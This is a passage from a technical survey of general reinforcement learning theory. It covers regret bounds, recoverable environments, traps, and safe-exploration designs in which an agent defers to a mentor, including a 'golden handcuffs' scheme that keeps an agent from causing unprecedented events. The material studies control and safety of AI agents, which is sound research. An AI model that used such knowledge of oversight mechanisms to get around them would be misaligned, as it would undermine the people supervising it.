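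Tossing a fair coin at every step attains this bound. In any environment, some optimal policy π is deterministic. Whatever the agent observes, the coin tosses match π's actions for the first t steps with probability 2^(−t), so the coin-tosser's expected reward at step t is at least 2^(−t) times π's. Summing over all steps gives a regret of at most 1/(2 − γ), which is the same 0.990.

By this standard, AIXI does slightly worse than a policy that chooses its actions by coin flip. If a policy always takes the same first action, the hidden sequence can start with the other one, which makes the policy's regret 1. A policy that moderately favours one action also does worse than the coin flip. If it takes action a first with probability 0.6, a sequence that starts with b can make its regret at least 0.992.

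The same argument applies after every history in which all rewards have been 1, so the criterion requires even odds there too. Suppose the left arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 and the right arm always gives 0. An agent that happens to pull left ten times in a row must still choose between the arms with even odds on the eleventh pull.

After a reward of 0, by contrast, the criterion may not constrain the agent. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, an agent can toss coins until its first 0 and then do anything without raising its worst-case regret. In the bandit, it could pull the right arm forever. If the best policy in an environment earns 0 at the first step, for example, its value is at most 0.99, so no policy can have a regret above 0.99 there, which is already below the worst case.

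Leaving out complicated environments would not change much. Suppose the hidden sequence has only ten actions, and matching them all leads to heaven. There are 1,024 such environments, and the sequence in each takes only ten bits to specify. With γ = 0.99, every policy has an average value of about 0.011 across them, so it has a regret of at least 0.989 in at least one.

### The prior behind the worst case

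Minimax regret uses no weights, but in a sense it selects a prior. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a game in which an agent chooses a policy and nature chooses a prior, neither knowing the other's choice. They prove that this game has a solution if there are finitely many environments, with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps. The minimax policy is then a best response to the prior that is worst for the agent.

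For the ten-action sequences, the worst prior gives all 1,024 environments equal weight. Every policy then has the same average value, as it does under the indifference prior. Choosing a policy by minimax regret therefore prepares the agent for a world where learning is useless, since the past actions in a random sequence contain no information about the next one.

This problem comes more from the class of environments than from the criterion. In experiments with much smaller classes, Kleine Buening and colleagues found that minimax policies were more robust than policies designed for a uniform prior. Someone who can list the environments an agent might face may well prefer minimax regret to an arbitrary prior.

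### Regret over time

Many results about learning concern a different kind of regret, which adds up undiscounted rewards over the first m steps:

Rₘ(π, μ) = (highest expected total reward of any policy) − (expected total reward of π).

Regret is sublinear if the average regret per step, Rₘ/m, goes to zero as m grows. A class of environments is learnable if a single policy has sublinear regret in all of them.

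Bandits with k arms are learnable, and the best achievable worst-case regret over m steps grows roughly as √(km). For ten arms and a million steps, this is about 3,200, or 0.3 per cent of the maximum reward. Leike also quotes a lower bound of about √(SAdm) for Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, where d measures how many steps it takes to get from one state to another and is infinite if there is a trap.

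The class of all computable environments isn't learnable, as Hutter's pair of heaven and hell environments shows. After m steps, a policy with a deterministic first action has regret 0 in one environment and m in the other, and a policy that chooses its first action by a fair coin toss has regret m/2 in both. Every policy therefore has regret of at least m/2 in one of the two, and nothing it learns after the first step can reduce this.

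### When an agent can recover

To rule out such cases, Leike assumes that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent follows the best policy from the start, and another follows any policy until step t. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the highest values the two can expect from step t onwards shrinks to zero as t grows, even for the worst choice of the second agent's policy.

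In Hutter's pair the difference is always 1, because one agent is in heaven and the other in hell. In a bandit it is always 0, because earlier pulls do not affect the rewards the arms will give.

Most environments lie between these extremes, and the discount matters for them. Suppose an agent can always undo its mistakes, but this takes ten steps without reward, after which it earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, recovery leaves it with a value of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, instead of 1. The loss is the same at every t, so the environment is not recoverable. With a growing horizon, the ten steps matter less over time. Leike suggests the discount e^(−√t)/√t, which gives them about 5 per cent of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step one million.

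His theorem states that if an environment is recoverable and a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there, the policy has sublinear regret. The discounts must meet three conditions:

- Every discount is positive. Otherwise the agent would not care how much reward it loses at some steps.
- The discounts never increase. If they went up and down, the agent might accept large losses at the steps with low weight.
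- The effective horizon grows more slowly than t. This rules out discounts of 1/t², for the same reason as with BayesExp.

Asymptotic optimality compares a policy only with the best continuation of its own history, and the proof first uses recoverability to remove this weakness. In a recoverable environment, that continuation eventually becomes almost as good as the one available to an agent that made no mistakes, so the policy's expected value from step t onwards comes close to that of any rival.

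It remains to turn discounted values into undiscounted totals. Suppose that from step t₀ onwards, no rival's expected value is ahead by ε or more. Leike shows that the regret after m steps is then at most

t₀ + ε · (m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the effective horizon at step m for the same ε. The first term covers the early steps, when the agent may lose everything. The second allows a loss of ε per step after that, and the third covers what the agent may have put off beyond step m.

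With Leike's discounts and ε = 0.01, the horizon at step one million is about 9,200. If t₀ is 1,000, the three terms add up to about 20,400, or 2 per cent of the maximum reward. After 100 million steps the bound is about 1.1 per cent. Since ε can be as small as we like, the average loss goes to zero.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) use this theorem in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* to show that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. They say that such a result can't avoid assuming recoverability.

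But the theorem puts no limit on t₀, and sublinear regret is compatible with any finite loss. In the earlier bandit with a dogmatic prior and an ε of one in a million, the Thompson agent needed more than 140 million steps on average to try the better arm. It lost 0.8 per step, so its regret passed 110 million before it began to level off.

### What the theorem leaves open

The converse of the theorem is false. Leike's example is a bandit with one arm that always pays 0 and another that always pays 1. A policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good arm otherwise. After a million steps it has made 20 bad pulls, so its regret is 20. But with γ = 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 below the optimum just before each of the infinitely many bad pulls. The policy therefore has sublinear regret and is weakly asymptotically optimal, but it is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

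Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret. Suppose one action gives reward 1 for ten steps and then leads to hell, where the reward is always 0, while the other gives 0.5 forever. With γ = 0.9, the first has normalised discounted value 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, against 0.5 for the second, so the optimal policy takes the first. After m ≥ 10 steps, its total reward is 10 instead of m/2. The agent's undiscounted regret therefore grows linearly because it discounts later rewards, even though its choice is optimal by its own standard.

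Recoverability does not help a computable agent either. Against any computable deterministic policy, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. This environment is recoverable, because the agent could start receiving 1 at any moment by acting differently. But the policy never does so, and its regret after m steps is m.

### Guarantees with a fixed learning time

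A stronger guarantee would bound in advance how long learning takes. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee does this with an accuracy ε, a small failure probability δ and a number of steps Λ. In every environment of the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's value is more than ε below the optimum on at most Λ steps. As with asymptotic optimality, the optimum is the best value achievable from the history the agent has reached.

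Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for any finite list of N environments, including ones with traps. Their algorithm, MERL, uses no weights. It keeps a list of the environments that are still plausible and finds the policy whose value differs most between two of them. If the difference is large enough, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward with both environments' forecasts. It removes an environment from the list once the total error of its forecasts is too large. When no policy's value differs much between the remaining environments, MERL follows the best policy for the first one on the list.

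A dogmatic prior cannot trap this agent, because an environment with a threat of hell counts for no more than any other. If the threat makes two forecasts differ, MERL tests it. (If the threat is real, MERL ends up in hell.)

The number of steps in the bound grows slightly faster than N, and Lattimore and colleagues show that near-linear growth is unavoidable in general. In their example, each of N environments has a different best action, and the agent must try them all to find out which environment it is in. The constants in the upper bound are also huge. For ten environments, γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the bound allows about ten trillion steps. If the N environments are all those with an n-bit description, N grows exponentially with n, and so does the bound.

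The method extends to some infinite classes. Two environments count as close if every policy has nearly the same value in both after any history. The algorithm can test groups of close environments instead of single environments if finitely many such groups cover the class, however close the environments in each group are required to be.

Lattimore and colleagues note that no such bound exists for the class of all computable environments. An example without traps shows why. At each step, the environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action matches the next bit of a sequence, and 0 otherwise. The first n bits are arbitrary and the rest are zeros. Averaged over all choices of the first n bits, any agent matches half of them, so for some choice it matches at most half. Since every such sequence is computable and n can be arbitrarily large, no fixed Λ is enough.

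Solomonoff's predictor faces the same sequences, but its guarantee still holds because its error bound, K, depends on the sequence. A similar guarantee for agents would again depend on the machine used to measure descriptions. Leike and colleagues describe asymptotic optimality in mean as roughly a PAC guarantee without a rate, and think concrete rates are "likely impossible" for classes this large.

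Even where PAC bounds exist, a small Λ does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent that jumps straight into a trap makes no further mistakes, since no other action there would do better. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes the policy with the smallest Λ does this, and they consider it a flaw in the criterion.

### Treating part of the belief as ignorance

A worst-case rule can also apply to only part of an agent's uncertainty. Some environments in AIXI's class have probabilities that add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest treating the shortfall as total ignorance about what happens next, rather than as a chance of death.

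On this reading, a belief corresponds to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible futures. This is an example of imprecise probability. The value of a policy is its lowest expected reward over the set, which is called a Choquet integral. Suppose an environment gives probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0. The missing 0.1 could belong to either, so the expected reward lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and the rule uses 0.6.

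The death reading would also give 0.6, because a dead agent receives no reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always give the same value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. AIXI with its usual rewards therefore behaves as before.

Treating the end of the interaction as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices if 0 is not a possible reward. In one of their examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a probability of one half of ending the interaction before the agent gets the reward. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the end means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, and always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end means ignorance, the agent still counts on at least 1 per step from that step on, because no possible reward is lower. This adds 2/3 to the value of action 2, for a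 total of 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

The weights matter as much as before, because Wyeth and Hutter still combine the environments in a mixture, with the usual weights of 2^(−K(ν)), and apply the worst-case rule only to the missing probability. A dogmatic prior doesn't need missing probability to deter AIXI from leaving the policy, since its environment δ gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure. With the usual rewards, an AIXI that uses the worst-case rule therefore keeps to the policy under a dogmatic prior, just as the original AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

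One could also treat the choice of prior as unknown and judge each policy by its lowest value under any universal prior. But some universal priors give almost all their weight to hell, so every policy's lowest value would again be arbitrarily close to 0. Switching to regret would lead back to the coin, because for any given policy, some universal prior puts almost all its weight on that policy's worst environment. A smaller set of priors could avoid both results, but someone would have to choose which priors to include.

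## What does asymptotic optimality cost when mistakes cannot be undone?

In his thesis, Leike concluded that asymptotic optimality is the only nontrivial standard for general agents that doesn't depend on a prior, but he acknowledged two weaknesses.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how badly an agent performs over any finite stretch of time. An agent could pull the worse arm of a bandit for a billion steps, then switch to Thompson sampling, and still be asymptotically optimal in mean. This fits badly with discounting, which gives the earliest steps the most weight.

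Asymptotic optimality also counts an agent stuck in a trap as optimal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that this makes even an agent that walks into hell at its first step a success. Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to investigate the traps, since any of them might hide a treasure. He credits Toby Ord with the resulting dilemma that an agent either ends up in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

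### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, turned this dilemma into a theorem about any event that could happen to an agent, such as its destruction. The event stays accessible if some situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and if a fixed, finite plan started in that situation would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

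The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1. This allows infinitely many single rewards of 1 but rules out near-maximal reward over most of the effective horizon, because an agent receiving that much reward has almost nothing to gain by trying something else. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

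Suppose a robot repeatedly passes a red button, and each press has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it. The robot has pressed the button five times and never will again. Now consider a second environment that is identical except that the sixth press leads to heaven. The robot's history fits both environments equally well. In the second, pressing the button would have value 1 every time the robot passes it, but the value of the robot's own policy stays below 1 by a margin that never shrinks to zero, so the robot isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

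The same argument works for any other number of presses, so a strongly optimal robot must keep pressing as long as it survives. Its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. For plans of several steps, the proof proceeds one step at a time. If the agent completes the first two steps infinitely often but the third only finitely often, then in some environment it is infinitely often one action away from heaven and doesn't take that action.

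Cohen and colleagues interpret the other outcome, in which destruction becomes inaccessible, as the agent being "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent that could not destroy itself if it tried must have lost much of its power to act. They mention mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had such means. The theorem also implies no danger for an agent playing a bandit, since no arm can destroy it.

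A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents, but it applies only if the dangerous situation recurs in a positive fraction of all steps, because these agents may neglect anything rarer. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without the No Heaven assumption.

### Exploring early and then stopping

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that has γ = 0.9 and two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, with steps numbered from 0. The agent assigns weight 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 always gives 0, and weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i.

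The chance that action 1 pays from the start is therefore 1/4. Trying it once and returning to action 0 after a failure is worth

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent explores.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100, and the chance that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another try is worth at most

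(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

so the agent stays with action 0. Its later rewards of 0.5 tell it nothing new, and it never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 500, the agent loses half the available reward forever.

Another try of action 1 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 1/11. After a failure at step s, the chance that action 1 will ever work is 1/(s + 3), so the agent stops exploring after any failure at step 8 or later. If failure led to hell instead of the loss of one reward, the agent would never try action 1, because the required chance would be one half and the chance that action 1 has started to work is always below that.

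Cohen and colleagues call such behaviour reasonable given their theorem. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal, but every further try would be a bad bet under its own prior.

### What Thompson sampling can lose

Exploration can sacrifice a lot of reward even without traps. The earlier bandit has a safe arm that gives a reward of 0.99 and 100 other arms, only one of which gives any reward. A Thompson agent that drew a new environment after every pull lost about 50 in total, while AIXI lost 0.01 per step, so the Thompson agent needs about 5,000 steps to catch up.

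If it follows each draw for 44 steps, as the general method requires when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it loses about 2,200 and needs about 220,000 steps. Its value at the start is then below 0.02, compared with 0.99 for AIXI, because its first draw is almost certainly wrong and the first 44 steps carry nearly all the discount weight.

If each of the 99 worthless arms now leads to hell, the Thompson agent lands there on its first pull with probability 0.99. From then on its gap is zero, so it counts as asymptotically optimal.

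### Dogmatic or prudent?

In the 2020 paper, one author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity for the rest of his life. Few people would call his prior dogmatic, but formally he resembles the agent that never pulls the right arm because it expects hell.

In the bandit with a dogmatic prior and ε = 0.1, the threat has weight 10/11. That weight would be sensible if the right arm were a switch that people had flipped in eleven power stations, destroying ten of them. AIXI makes the same calculation in both cases because the formulas contain only the weight, not the reason for it.

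Requiring a minimum amount of exploration doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two physical theories fit all the evidence, and the only experiment that can distinguish them would destroy the world if the first were true. Whether to run it even once depends on how probable the first theory is. A bad prior can also make a fatal action seem worthwhile, by giving high weight to an environment where that action leads to heaven. As Ebtekar and Cohen point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or enters them.

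### A forced learning phase

Someone who knows more than the agent could provide knowledge that its prior lacks. In an online discussion of the 2015 result, one reader proposed that an operator override the agent's actions during a long learning phase. In the bandit, the operator would make the agent pull the right arm, and the agent would learn from the reward of 1 that the threat was false. The reader conceded that an absurd prior would take extremely long to correct.

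Another reader asked how the operator would know when to stop. The agent's prior might favour a world just like ours except that blowing up the sun makes wonderful things happen, and no safe learning phase could refute that.

A small change to the dogmatic prior shows that no fixed length is enough. If the phase lasts N steps, let the threatening environment δ behave like the mixture ξ for those N steps, whatever the agent does, and punish departures from π only afterwards. δ and ξ make the same predictions until then, so their weights are still in the ratio 1 to ε when the phase ends. AIXI then follows π as long as its expected value from doing so exceeds ε.

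The proposal also assumes that the operator knows which actions are safe to force. If the operator forces the agent into a trap, discovering the mistake afterwards will not get the agent out.

### Advisors who avoid traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) states precise assumptions about the helper. The agent can delegate any single action to this advisor and watch what the advisor does. In every state, the advisor must avoid all actions that enter a trap, meaning a state that makes regret grow linearly from then on. The advisor must also have at least some fixed probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

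The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It works much like a Thompson agent, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates to the advisor.

Suppose the left arm gives 0.2, while the right arm either gives 1 or leads to hell. The advisor never pulls the right arm if it leads to hell, but pulls it 5 per cent of the time if it is safe. When the agent wants to pull right, it has to delegate to the advisor. If the arm is safe, the agent sees the advisor pull it after about 20 delegations on average, and so learns that it is safe without any risk. If the agent starts with even odds and sees 100 delegations without a right pull, the probability that the right arm is safe falls to about 0.6 per cent. Once this probability drops below a set threshold, the agent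 discards the hypothesis that the arm is safe and stops delegating.

Once γ is close enough to 1, making 1 − γ 10,000 times smaller divides Kosoy's bound on the lost value by 10 and multiplies the typical number of delegations by only about 10. But the result covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound on the loss grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so the result doesn't extend to AIXI's infinite class.

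Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for all computable environments. It resembles Inq, but a mentor chooses the action when it explores. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. If its effective horizon is bounded, its probability of deferring shrinks to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The mentor may be far from optimal, but their policy must belong to the class that Mentee considers.

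In an experiment, Mentee ran on a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

Mentee's theorem doesn't assume that the mentor avoids traps, but it also doesn't guarantee that Mentee will avoid them. Mentee may enter one while pursuing reward on its own. The theorem shares the second weakness of asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the history Mentee has reached, and if Mentee is already in hell, the mentor can do no better from there.

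### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues avoid this weakness by starting the mentor and the agent in the same state and running them separately. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1.

In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that even with a mentor who can avoid catastrophe with certainty, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help at a rate that doesn't fall to zero or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They therefore assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their agent asks for help when nothing in its experience is close enough to its current situation.

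The 2025 paper extends this method to achieving high reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. The mentor need not be optimal, and the agent needs no prior over environments, but the agent must see the full state and measure distances between states correctly. If n numbers describe each state, the regret bound grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per step after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.53 for n = 10, so the guarantee is weak when each state takes many numbers to describe.

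Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an action known to be safe. In each round the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that similar situations give similar rewards and that committing gives a positive reward in the most familiar situation. Their algorithm commits only in situations that are familiar enough, and its regret is sublinear if all situations come from one fixed distribution.

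Caution stops helping when every situation is too unfamiliar. Suppose that in all 1,000 situations, committing might give 1 every time or −999 every time. If the two cases are equally likely, an agent that never commits forgoes 500 on average, and an agent that commits once to find out loses about as much. The problem is harder still in AIXI's class, which includes environments where abstaining itself leads to hell.

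### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen use AIXI's avoidance of hell as a safety device. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2 per cent lowers this upper bound to −1, the level at which a mentor takes over.

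Unprecedented events trigger this rule. For any event that has not yet happened, the prior gives some weight to environments where its first occurrence makes the reward −L forever, with more weight for simpler events. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length of event E's description and C is a constant, the agent never causes E on its own before a mentor has.

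Here the threats stay improbable but the possible loss is enormous, whereas a dogmatic prior makes one threat very probable. The agent is also free to do anything a mentor has already done safely.

The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor. With γ = 0.9, mentors direct about a fifth of its steps around step one million, but less than half a per cent around step one trillion. Handing over control lets the agent compete with its best mentor at almost all times, though the comparison again starts from the history the agent has reached.

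The mentors must never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation that the agent created. With γ = 0.9, a weight of 2^(−20) on the true environment and L = 2^20, the bound allows the safety rule to call a mentor on about 145 million steps. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it also avoids beneficial events that no mentor could bring about. Which events count as "simple" still depends on the universal machine, so if a catastrophe has a long description on the chosen machine, only a huge L prevents it.

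Nobody can run this agent exactly, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens when a learned predictor replaces the ideal mixture. The predictor's error can be small on average but large on rare histories. For example, an expected error of 0.001 bits over all training histories still allows an error of a full bit on a history with probability one in 1,000. Unprecedented situations are rare in training, so the predictor may be least reliable when the agent has to decide whether to call a mentor. If the error in the agent's forecast has a known bound, lowering the threshold for calling a mentor can ensure that the agent defers whenever the ideal agent would have.
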